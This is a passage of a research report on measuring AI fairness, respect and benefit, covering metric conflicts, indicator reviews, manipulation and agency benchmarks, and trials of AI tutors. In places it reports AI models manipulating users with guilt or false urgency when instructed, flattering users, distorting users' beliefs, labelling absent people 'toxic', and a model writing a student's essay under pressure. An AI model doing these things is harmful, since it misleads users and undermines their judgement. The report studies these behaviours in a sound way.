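The four-fifths rule covers employment, but an assessor could apply it to the benefits model. The model fails if the assessor compares the rates at which people in each group are flagged (12.5% and 25%, a ratio of 0.5), but passes if the assessor compares the rates at which they are not flagged (75% and 87.5%, a ratio of 0.86), even though the decisions are the same. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, point out that the ratio generally changes when it is calculated for the opposite outcome.

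Selection is the good outcome in hiring, so the closest equivalent here is not being flagged, and the model passes under that reading of the rule. Almost any system that imposes a rare burden would also pass. If the agency flagged 2% of group A and 1% of group B, the ratio of the groups' unflagged rates would be 0.99.

A threshold of 0.8 therefore means little until someone decides which outcome to count, and that choice can determine the result. Agencies use the number as a convention for deciding which cases to examine more closely, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A smaller difference can count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it rests on a few people. If the model flags six of 24 claimants in one group and three of 24 in the other, the ratio is still 0.5, but chance could easily explain the difference.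 At the same rates with 1,000 claimants in each group, chance almost certainly could not explain it.

Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the four-fifths rule, according to Watkins and colleagues. Such a test has the advantage of giving the same answer whether the assessor counts the people who were flagged or those who were not. But in a group of a million claimants it would detect even a trivial difference, so someone still has to judge whether the difference is large enough to matter.

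Software developers have copied the ratio into popular fairness toolkits under the name "disparate impact", without the exceptions or the employer's chance to justify the practice. The version that Watkins and colleagues criticise also compares a minority with the majority, whereas the guidelines compare each group with the group that does best. A user may wrongly conclude that a ratio of 0.81 makes a system lawful.

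The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives November 2026 as the projected date for final action, with effect from January 2027. The US Justice Department had earlier concluded, in an opinion that National Law Review dates to 9 June 2026, that the guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. Workers could still sue after the rescission, because the disparate impact test would remain in the statute.

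One part of the guidelines is useful without any threshold. If two selection procedures serve an employer about equally well, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. A benefits agency could likewise prefer a model that detects as much fraud with a smaller gap, without deciding how large a gap is acceptable.

### Ways around the conflict

One reply is that exact equality is unnecessary. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes experiments on 18 real datasets in which many models came close to satisfying the conflicting measures once researchers allowed small disparities. A similar compromise is possible for the benefits model. If its precision were 65% in group A and 55% in group B, with detection still at 75%, the false positive rates would be 10.1% and 6.8%. The gap between those rates would shrink from about seven percentage points to about three, but precision would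 differ by ten points.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that such compromises have a limit. A system can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if base rates are close to equal or prediction is close to perfect. How close they must be depends on how much disparity people will tolerate and how they measure it. If the model improved to 95% precision in both groups, the false positive rates would fall to about 1.0% and 0.4%, so the agency could report a difference of about half a percentage point. But the ratio between them would still be 2.25, and group A would still bear two-thirds of the wrongful flags. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) studies such ratios instead of differences and derives further impossibility results for them. The difference seems the better guide if a wrongful flag means filling in a form, but people in group A have good reason to care about the ratio if a flag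 can lead to someone losing their home.

Another reply is to choose the measure by what is at stake. If a flag brings a penalty, the false positive rate matters most because it measures how often innocent people are flagged. If a flag brings extra help, the people harmed are those the model misses, so the detection rate matters most. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes how models tend to give less extreme scores to groups whose outcomes are harder to predict, so a programme that offers help to people with the highest scores is likely to under-represent these groups. Their members could miss out on help because the model has worse information about them, even if their needs are just as great.

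This reply works well when one harm clearly outweighs the others, but often none does. Innocent claimants care about false positives, taxpayers about undetected fraud, and investigators about wasted checks. In criminal justice, the estimates that Chouldechova cites treat missing a reoffender as anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as wrongly labelling someone high-risk. Those figures would justify very different cutoffs. The agency should at least choose its measure before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose one that the model passes.

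The agency can also leave the model alone and change what it does when someone is flagged. Chouldechova analyses a simple policy in which high-risk people get a heavier penalty than everyone else. The gap between the two groups in the average penalty for innocent people is the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. Suppose a flag suspends payments for eight weeks. Innocent people in group A then lose an average of seven days of payments, and those in group B lose about three. If the agency instead kept paying and asked flagged claimants for a document that took an hour to find, the false positive rates would be the same, but the average gap would be about four minutes.

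This seems the most useful reply, because it reduces the harm to both groups without requiring anyone to settle which measure is correct. It does not remove the insult of being suspected more often, and it isn't always available, since a court deciding whether to jail someone before trial has fewer mild options than a benefits office.

Finally, the impossibility results treat base rates as fixed, but base rates can change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) considers people who change their behaviour in response to the classifier. If these changes made the groups' base rates equal, the conflict would disappear. If an agency's records count mistakes on a form as fraud, and many people in group A make such mistakes, the agency might equalise the rates fairly by simplifying the form. It might also equalise them by threatening group A with harsher penalties, but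 that would treat the groups unequally.

### General-purpose models

All these measures require a defined decision, a list of groups and a record of who was guilty or qualified. A general-purpose language model that writes letters, summarises CVs and gives medical advice has no single false positive rate. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2025), Anthis, Lum and colleagues reviewed the main technical definitions of fairness and argued that each either does not extend to such models or is infeasible in practice. There are too many possible combinations of uses, populations and sensitive characteristics to test.

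Matsui Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ between groups, developers cannot guarantee that every product built on a model is fair without making the model useless for prediction. A hiring firm, for instance, might use a language model to convert each CV into a list of numbers, known as features, and train its own ranking tool on those. If the features contained no trace of an applicant's group, the tool could not discriminate. But features that carry no information about group, either overall or among people with the same outcome, also carry no information about the outcome, so the firm could use them only to rank applicants at random.

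Partly cleaned features can still be useful. Matsui Smola and Smola calculate the best available trade-off between fairness and predictive power, and find that it gets worse as the gap in base rates grows. The gap depends on the task. The same two groups might repay loans at equal rates but have very different rates of a particular disease. A developer therefore can't work out the right amount of cleaning without knowing what customers will use the model for.

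Treating groups identically can also be a mistake. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Wang, Phan and colleagues tested ten language models on 16,000 questions, including many for which the correct answer depends on the group. For example, US law on compulsory military service treats men and women differently, so it is wrong to answer that the same rules apply to both. The researchers found that common methods for reducing bias could make models worse at recognising such differences.

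An impact assessment of a general-purpose model therefore can't replace an assessment of each later use. The developer can report how the model behaves on particular tests, but only the deployer knows which decision the model will inform, so the deployer has to compute the error rates.

### What group measures leave out

Every figure in the benefits example depends on knowing who committed fraud, but in practice the agency knows only whom it caught. Suppose the true rate is 20% in both groups, but past investigators found all the fraud in group A and only half of it in group B. The records would then show base rates of 20% and 10%, as in the example, and the model's detection rate in group B would appear to be 75%. But group B would actually contain 200 guilty people, and the model would have flagged between 75 and 125 of them, depending on how many of the 50 flagged people recorded as innocent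 were guilty. The true detection rate would therefore be between 37.5% and 62.5%.

The agency could not discover this by recalculating its metrics, because they all use the same records. It would have to investigate a random sample of claims from both groups with equal care. Crime data have the same weakness. Kleinberg and colleagues describe recidivism as future arrest, so someone who reoffends without being caught counts as not having reoffended. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will have a higher recorded base rate even if they behave no differently.

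Group measures also concern distributive justice, meaning who gets which benefits and burdens. They leave out procedural justice, which concerns how an organisation reaches its decisions. Two agencies could have identical error rates even if only one of them tells claimants what it suspects and hears their side before stopping a payment.

Assessors can measure parts of a procedure, such as the share of people who get a reason for the decision or the time an appeal takes, but these numbers can also be misleading. If ten of the 100 innocent people flagged in group A appeal and nine win, the agency can report that 90% of appeals succeed, even though 91 innocent people still have a decision against them. Assessors would learn more from surveying people who did not appeal than from the success rate.

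Recourse is a person's ability to change an outcome through their own actions. A model might flag one claimant for a missing payslip and another for having been born abroad. The first can send the payslip, but the second can do nothing. Error rates would stay the same if the agency swapped one reason for the other. An assessor could test recourse by changing the facts a claimant can change and checking whether the flag goes away.

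The Atlantic Council's *Getting from commitment to content in AI and data ethics* (2021) adds recognition justice, which concerns how a system represents people. It argues that different principles of justice matter in different settings, and that no single formula can combine or rank them. Justice may sometimes require an organisation not to use AI, even if AI would be more accurate. In the report's example, a society might keep trial by jury even if an algorithm were better at telling the guilty from the innocent.

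A fraud model can also be fair to both groups within an unfair programme. The benefit may be too small to live on, or the rules so complicated that honest people break them. The government may check every poor family's claim while rarely auditing wealthy people's taxes. Comparing groups A and B can't detect this unjust difference in scrutiny, because both groups contain only benefit claimants.

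## Reviews of existing indicators, and the measurement of respect

Fairness has so many indicators that an assessor has to choose between them, but several other principles have hardly any. The fullest count is in *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025), which reviews computing papers that claim to measure how well AI systems follow ethical principles. It uses the eleven principles from Jobin and colleagues' review of published guidelines.

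### The Rismani review

The researchers searched two large collections of computing papers, the ACM Digital Library and the publications of the engineering institute IEEE, for work from January 2017 to August 2023. They tried 108 search queries and kept 22, which returned 1,677 papers. They found another 310, some from as early as 2011, in the reference lists of relevant papers, and three experts suggested 40 more. They finished collecting papers in February 2024.

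After removing duplicates, four researchers screened 1,618 titles and abstracts. At least two researchers read each one, and the lead author settled disagreements. To be included, a paper had to be peer-reviewed and measure a system without a physical body, which ruled out self-driving cars. The team read 593 papers in full and kept 257, which contained 791 measures.

For each measure, the team recorded the principle, the part of the system it applied to and any stated standard for judging the result. They also decided what kind of harm the measure could indicate. Two researchers independently coded the first 100 measures for harm, then agreed on a common approach. The lead author coded most of the rest, so the harm categories depend a good deal on one person's judgment.

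| Principle | Measures | Share | What they mostly examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 | 46.4% | The model or its output |
| Transparency | 167 | 21.1% | The model or its output |
| Privacy | 112 | 14.2% | The data |
| Trust | 84 | 10.6% | How users interact with the output |
| The other seven | 79 | 10.0% | How users interact with the output |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because 23 measures covered more than one principle. The other seven principles are autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence, solidarity, dignity, sustainability and responsibility. Together they account for 79 measures, 17 of them for sustainability. The other six average about ten each.

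Only 213 of the 791 measures (26.9%) came with a criterion. Most of these concerned fairness and required some kind of parity between groups, but few papers discussed how far from parity a system could be before it needed changing. One criterion for transparency was that a good explanation should be sparse, but an assessor can't use this to decide whether an explanation with eight factors is too long.

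Rismani and colleagues also found no case of anyone tracing a measurement of one component, such as the data or the model, to a harm that users later suffered. The HONEST score, for example, is the share of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. It shows that people might read something hurtful, but not whether anyone did or how it affected them. The research on US health software showed that such tracing is possible, but it requires data about people as well as the model.

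The count covers measures that computing researchers published. It does not show which measures organisations use or how good they are, and one valid indicator of dignity would be more useful than 367 doubtful ones. Psychologists have long studied autonomy and dignity, but the count includes their scales only if a computing paper used them. Rismani, Davis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems* that their focus may under-represent work from policy and the social sciences. The database search also ended less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, so it misses nearly all the research on how chatbots affect their users' choices.

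No later count on this scale seems to exist. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) is a smaller review that drew on 63 publications, and its rules allowed preprints, white papers and standards. It used seven EU principles, including human agency and oversight. It found that fairness had the most developed metrics, and it could offer only "starting points" for the other six principles. The two reviews found a similar imbalance, although they used different searches and different lists of principles.

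### Feelings, behaviour and consent

Some indicators of respect rely on asking people how they feel. Scales of perceived control measure how much influence users feel they have over an outcome, and dehumanisation scales measure whether they feel treated as objects or as less than fully human. A person who feels treated as an object has a complaint worth investigating, but answers also depend on what people know and expect. For example, a patient who has waited a year for an appointment may feel grateful even when treated carelessly.

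Other indicators measure behaviour. The acceptance rate is how often people follow a system's suggestions. If a loan officer accepts 95% of a program's recommendations, the officer may be deferring blindly, or the program may be right 95% of the time. A better test would mix in some bad recommendations and count how many the officer follows. Researchers also measure shifts in a person's decision threshold. For example, the officer might start refusing applicants at a 15% chance of default instead of 20%. Again, the officer may have learned something or may just be deferring to the program.

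Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tried to separate how an AI influences people from how much it changes their opinions and actions. Their nine studies for Google DeepMind had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Each person gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, then either chatted with the model Gemini 3 Pro or read cards with one-sided arguments. Afterwards they gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by donating part of their bonus.

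The model had a hidden goal in every chat, but the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, in only half of them. In the policy chats, 30.3% of its replies were manipulative with that instruction and 8.8% without it. Yet the two versions often did not differ significantly in how many people changed their minds or acted. Appeals to fear and guilt were even correlated with less change, although the researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested.

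Counting manipulative replies is a poor guide to how far people will move. How far they move is also a poor guide to whether they were manipulated, because people can change their minds for good reasons. Akbulut and colleagues call the use of manipulative techniques "process harm" and its harmful results "outcome harm". Respect is mainly about the process, since a salesman who lies to a customer has wronged that customer even if the lie fails. The EU AI Act, by contrast, bans manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

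The most direct indicator of consent is still the kind of comprehension test that the Belmont commission suggested. Akbulut and colleagues had invented the charities, funds and supplements in their studies, so they ended with an explanation and a compulsory test of this kind. Such a test can't show that consent was free, though, because an applicant could know exactly which data a ranking tool will use and still have no other way to apply.

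*SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) covers a later stage, when an AI agent acts for someone who has already set limits on what it may share. The agent deals with a platform that has different aims, such as collecting more personal data. Among 17 models, the ones most faithful to their users were also the least intrusive. But the models did worse than a simple rule-based program, and adding a checklist or a firewall did little to close the gap. The users were all invented, so the benchmark tests whether agents obey consent rules but can't show whether a real person understood and freely chose them.

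### HumanAgencyBench and later benchmarks

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) define human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately by acting in their environment. They tested 25 language models on six behaviours they think support agency.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | What scores well | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | Asking for it | 24.2% |
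| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, above money | Accepting the user's priority | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long paragraph | Pointing it out | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | Leaving it to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance but not the answer | Guiding without answering | 33.5% |
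| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | Declining and explaining the risks | 33.0% |

One AI model wrote the questions, 500 for each behaviour, and another marked the answers. Each answer starts with ten points and loses some for each fault. An answer that gives the full solution to a student who asked not to see it loses seven points.

The scores varied greatly, even among one company's models. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% on social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%, a weakness that matters a lot for respect. The newest models tested date from 2025, and developers have since released several generations, so the results are now more useful for judging the method than for choosing a chatbot.

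The marking is fairly reliable. Sturgeon and colleagues compared four AI judges and found that agreement between pairs ranged from about 0.72 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They also had 468 people mark 900 answers. The main AI judge's agreement with the average human mark was 0.58, while the average person's agreement with the other people was 0.32. They suspect that participants lacked time or expertise. Alternatively, people may disagree about what supporting someone's agency involves, in which case the AI judges may agree with one another only because they share an interpretation.

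Validity is harder to establish. Nobody has shown that people who use high-scoring models end up with more control over their lives. The marking scheme also reflects one view of what respect requires. Suppose an exhausted woman asks a chatbot to choose between two job offers and promises to follow its advice. Asking for a decision is a choice, but a model that makes the decision for her loses points. The two parts of respect conflict here, as they did in the Belmont commission's example of prisoners. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that definitions of agency are contested and warn developers not to treat the score as a target.

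Later benchmarks use longer conversations. *CogManip* (2026) scores 13 models from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies. It also gives the user a "resistance index" from 0 to 1, but another language model plays the user. A simulated user's resistance to flattery doesn't establish that a lonely human would resist it.

*HAS-Bench* (2026) varies human agency, meaning how much control a person has, with equal partnership as the default, and measures the effect on task success, safety, collaboration and the human effort required. The results could help a company decide where to involve people, but they can't show whether the company respects those people, because respect may require giving someone a say even if doing so makes the results slightly worse.

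### A writer who feels free

Someone might write a short essay on the death penalty using a program that suggests how to finish each sentence. The writer can ignore every suggestion, but the suggestions all favour one side.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, ran two experiments of this kind with 2,582 people. Participants' opinions moved towards the AI's position in their essays and in a survey afterwards, and most participants did not notice the bias. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), more than half of the participants whose views the model opposed still agreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable.

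A program like this would probably score well on a scale of perceived control, but *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with AI, suggests that such a score could be misleading. It draws on theories of self-persuasion, which hold that people are more influenced by arguments they produce or develop themselves, especially when they feel in charge of their decisions. The study does not prove cause and effect, but if these theories apply here, people who feel more in control could be easier to steer.

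The acceptance rate could miss the problem too, because a writer can reject a suggested sentence and still write the next paragraph about its point. A comparison group works better. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), people who saw an AI summary above or among their search results held views closer to its stance than people who saw no summary. No individual could have reported that effect, because it appears only in the difference between the groups.

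User approval is not a safe substitute. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions. It found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

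Approval was above average even when a user showed signs of having adopted a false belief. It fell well below average when users had acted against their own values, probably because many of them had said they regretted it. People may complain about being steered mainly after they notice it.

These figures depend on the AI model's ratings. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of them were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels. A rater who always answered "mild" would also be within one level unless the human had chosen "severe".

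### An applicant who never uses the system

The problem is different for a job applicant whom a ranking tool rejects, because the tool affects the applicant's life by influencing the recruiter's choice, not any choice the applicant makes.

All the autonomy and dignity measures in the Rismani review concern the interaction between a system's output and its user, and in hiring the user is the recruiter. If the recruiter feels fully in control, overrules a third of the rankings and can explain how the software works, the tool would score well on all of these measures, even if the applicants never learned that software had ranked their CVs. A HumanAgencyBench score for the underlying model would be just as irrelevant to how applicants are treated, since they never talk to the model.

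An assessor could ask applicants the questions instead. The review includes a suitable one, agreement with the statement "I understand the process by which the decision was made", though it lists this as a measure of perceived fairness. But people can rate only the treatment they know about. If the employer doesn't tell applicants about the software, a survey of those rejected will mostly measure how they feel about rejection.

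Chatbots judge absent people as well. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, potentially distorted beliefs were most often about somebody else's state of mind, and Claude sometimes labelled people "toxic" or "narcissistic". The researchers counted this as a risk to the user, who might form a false belief. It also bears on respect for the person described, who could not give their side and may never learn of the conversation.

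### Notice, refusal and appeal

For the applicant, facts about the procedure are probably better evidence than any of these scores. An assessor can find out whether the employer tells applicants about the software, whether they can refuse it without being disadvantaged, and whether they can appeal to someone with the power to change the decision. Two assessors should usually agree on the answers, and the questions apply to everyone the system evaluates. These facts are also more closely linked to respect, because telling people what is happening and hearing their side is part of respecting them, whereas a high score for perceived control is at most a sign that someone has done so.

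Hiding the use of software is strong evidence of disrespect unless the employer has a good reason for secrecy, as a fraud investigator might. Disclosing it is much weaker evidence of respect, because an employer could announce that it rates applicants' honesty from their faces, offer an appeal and still treat them with contempt.

*AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* (Neuroscience News) reports that explaining the AI's bias to participants, before or after they wrote, did not reduce its influence on their opinions. A warning label acknowledges a person's right to know but may not protect their judgement. Assessors still need an experiment with a comparison group to measure how a system that makes suggestions influences its users.

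A right to refuse or appeal may have no practical effect. For example, an applicant who opts out of the software might wait six weeks for a human to read the CV, by which time the employer has filled the job. An assessor could check for this by comparing how often people who refuse and people who accept get interviews, adjusting for qualifications. The assessor could also submit appeals in test cases with known errors and count how many errors the reviewers correct. These checks produce rates that need thresholds, so procedural evidence still requires some measurement. But the rates describe how the employer treats applicants, which is closer to respect than the recruiter's sense of control is.

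This preference for procedural facts over scores rests on argument, since neither the Rismani review nor the benchmarks compare the two. Assessors could test it by telling a sample of rejected applicants exactly how the employer reached its decision and asking whether they object to the way it treated them. They could then check whether notice and appeal predict those answers better than the scores do. This method would be less reliable for the writer, who might learn about the biased suggestions, keep the new opinion and see nothing to object to.

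## Trials and benchmarks of benefit and harm to people

Before deploying software that ranks job applicants, an employer can tell an assessor whether it will disclose the software and hear appeals. It can't yet know whether the software will benefit anyone, because beneficence depends on what happens to people afterwards. Before full deployment, an assessor can forecast the effects, test the system on simulated users, or give it to a limited number of real people and measure what changes.

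### Well-being indicators in IEEE 7010

IEEE published its standard 7010 in 2020 as a recommended practice for assessing how AI systems affect human well-being. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), who helped to develop the standard, describe it in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*. It has twelve domains of well-being, including health, work, education, community, the economy and mental well-being. An organisation using it works through four steps:

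1. Staff list the system's intended and unintended users and uses, and the ways it could help or harm people.
2. They consult users and other affected people, then choose the relevant domains and indicators for each.
3. They collect data on those indicators from surveys, focus groups, public sources or the system itself.
4. They use the results to improve the system, then repeat the process.

*Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation* (Havrda and Rakova, 2020) applies this kind of assessment to an imaginary company that is developing an AI assistant for parents. The assistant suggests games, texts to read aloud and online content for children. It could help disadvantaged families in particular, but parents might spend less time with their children, and the children might become addicted to screens. The company consults parents, nurseries, regulators, local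 government and civil society groups in the city where it plans a pilot.

One indicator could be how many hours parents and children spend together each week. The company would record a baseline before families received the assistant, then measure again at intervals. A fall in the average from ten hours to eight would be a warning, but the end of the summer holidays might explain it. Havrda and Rakova therefore look to public policy evaluation, in which researchers compare people who took part in a programme with similar people who did not.

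Before anyone uses the system, assessors using the standard can produce a list of possible effects, a set of indicators, a baseline and a plan for collecting data. This preparation is useful because nobody can measure a baseline after launch, and a company that publishes its indicators in advance can't quietly switch to more flattering ones. But Schiff and colleagues say that assessors can't finish an assessment at the design stage, because they have to measure impacts in real settings. By their definition, a tool that only anticipates impacts is not an impact assessment, which would exclude many of the forms that organisations complete before launch.

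The company also has to choose indicators that its product could plausibly affect. Schiff and colleagues give air pollution as an example of something developers can measure with validated indicators. However, a single app would barely affect a city's air quality, so an unchanged reading would be weak evidence of the app's impact or lack of it.

### Simulated users in ImpactBench

Developers can gather evidence before release by simulating users. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. They treat human flourishing as doing well psychologically, physically and socially. The psychological domain includes learning, emotional health and control over one's own life. The physical domain includes health, safety, privacy and money, and the social domain includes relationships, culture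 and legal rights. They accept that no single idea of flourishing holds across all cultures and invite outside experts to propose additions.

The benchmark has 809 metrics from 26 sources, including HumanAgencyBench. Of these, 460 test for helpful behaviour, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning. The other 349 test for harmful behaviour, such as excessive flattery, and a model passes these by avoiding the behaviour.

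For each metric, an AI model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. A second model played the user for up to six turns and tried to make the tested model fail. In one scenario, a learner asks the model to choose between a design course and a programming course for them, then mentions that the enrolment deadline is close. A third model read the whole conversation and judged whether the behaviour had occurred.

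| Area | Showed the helpful behaviour | Avoided the harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| All metrics | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |
| Physical health | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |

On health, the models usually gave useful information but often also diagnosed the user or recommended medication without a clinician. Learning had the lowest scores of all 14 areas. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay and called it "ready to paste in".

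The models' scores varied much more for avoiding harm (29.8% to 68.4%) than for being helpful (59.2% to 75.1%). A company choosing a model for a product would therefore learn more from the harm-avoidance scores.

When the automated judge assessed the same 240 conversations three times, it gave the same answer every time for 82.5% of them. Nineteen outside experts also reviewed conversations for 18 of the metrics, and the judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of the cases used for this comparison. Pairs of experts agreed with each other less often, between 44% and 73% of the time, on the four metrics where several of them rated the same conversations. They agreed least about whether a model had supported learning step by step. Experts thought the example conversations tested the metric adequately in only 20 of 33 assessments.

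The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested, and it came second both for being helpful and for avoiding harm. A model might give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, and the experts reviewed too few metrics to rule this out. Luna's rank also depends on the weighting. It falls from second to fourth at avoiding harm if each of the 25 sources with metrics for harmful behaviour counts equally, instead of each conversation.

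### From simulated conversations to real people

Like HumanAgencyBench, ImpactBench measures behaviour that may lead to benefit or harm, not the benefit or harm itself, as Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge. Its failure rates also don't measure how often these behaviours occur in ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to cause failures. Six-turn conversations are too short to reveal effects that build up over months, such as dependence on the model or the loss of a skill.

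Some evidence suggests that the behaviours matter. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites an experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams without it. A version that guided students like a tutor avoided this harm. ImpactBench makes the same distinction by penalising a model for doing a student's work.

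A stronger check would randomly assign real people to different models and test whether those given higher-scoring models ended up better off. *StudentBench* (2026) has a suitable design. It randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, a graduate admissions test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and divided the AI group among several models. AI and human tutoring led to equivalent gains. If the models that taught best in StudentBench also scored best on ImpactBench's learning metrics, developers would have a good reason to trust ImpactBench's simulated results for learning. They would need separate trials to check its results for loneliness or health.

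### Three trials of AI tutors

A trial with real users can measure benefit directly if it has a fair comparison group. In Arizona, about 6,000 middle-school pupils had access to an AI maths tutor called Goblins. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) higher than similar pupils who used it less. But Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, points out that the regular users may have scored higher because they were more motivated. A randomised trial avoids this problem by choosing at random who gets the system.

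Three randomised trials reported in 2026 had very different results.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | University of Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,763 pupils in 48 classes | Pupils below grade level in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors |
| Assigned at random | Classes within each school and grade | Grades within each school | Instructors of the same or similar courses |
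| Use of the tutor | In half of maths lessons for eight weeks, led by the teacher | Optional help during daily remedial sessions over two years | Optional help on the course website for a semester |
| Comparison | Ordinary lessons | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software | The same or similar courses without the tutor |
| Measure | Maths test by an outside firm | The district's standard maths test | Final course grade |
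| Effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | −0.37 SD in sections of the same course |

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the trial in Sierra Leone, which tested the Guided Learning feature of Google's Gemini. The teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. The gain would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. The comparison classes had neither the devices nor the new lesson format, so the trial measured the effect of the whole package, not Gemini alone.

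In Tennessee, pupils practised maths on the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. Oreopoulos and Low found that the gains were similar to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without AI. Low use of the tutor may explain this. Records from the second year show that 96% of pupils tried it, but the typical pupil sent it a message on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but pupils did not send noticeably more messages.

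In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the organisation's founder and chief executive, prefers a higher figure from the same paper, a gain of 0.14 SD for a full year of active participation. The figure is legitimate, but it measures the effect of taking part actively, while a school district deciding whether to adopt the program needs to know the effect of assigning it to pupils, including those who leave the sessions or barely practise. Neither figure isolates the effect of the AI.

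*Making AI Tutoring Productive* does separate the effect of the AI from that of the software around it. The researchers randomly assigned more than 6,000 pupils in the same Tennessee district to either AI help or the ordinary help in a practice program. Pupils with AI help worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but answered more accurately. But accuracy during practice is a weak sign of learning. Oreopoulos and Low report that, in a companion experiment in the district, AI help made pupils more likely to get the next question right, but its effect on a test a week later was small and uncertain.

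The Maryland trial is the closest of the three to a pre-deployment assessment. Barshay reports that the university had built an AI assistant and planned to offer it to all 40,000 students, but the provost asked for a study first. Liu, Sweet and colleagues found in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* that grades fell and that students participated much less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes (a drop of 0.90 SD). About 74% of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work.

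If grades follow a bell curve, a loss of 0.37 SD would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all the courses in the trial, including those compared only with similar courses, the loss was 0.29 SD and the evidence was weaker. Grades are also an imperfect measure of learning. In courses that give credit for online participation, part of the loss could reflect missing work rather than less learning.

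### Carrying a result from one setting to another

The average of the three effects is close to zero, but it describes none of the trials well. The trials tested different tools, on people of different ages, and made different comparisons. They don't show whether AI tutors in general help or harm learning.

An assessor applying one of these results elsewhere has to ask what caused it and whether the same conditions would apply. In Sierra Leone, the teacher set the task and pupils used Gemini during the lesson, and 69% of them reached the planned 12 hours. A school that copied the software but left pupils to use it at home would have little reason to expect the same gain. Its result might be closer to the one in Tennessee, where pupils chose whether to ask for help.

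Teacher involvement does not fully explain the difference in results either. Maryland's instructors chose the material the assistant used and could set it to tutor students instead of answering directly, yet grades fell. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed the AI tools themselves, and learning rose by 0.32 SD. That trial mostly used supervised exams on paper, so the choice of measure may explain some of the difference.

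Even within a single experiment, the result can depend on the measure. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Access to AI raised their scores on later unaided knowledge tests by 0.27 SD, but the quality of their essays changed little. A university that cared about analytical writing would learn little about AI's effect on it from the test scores.

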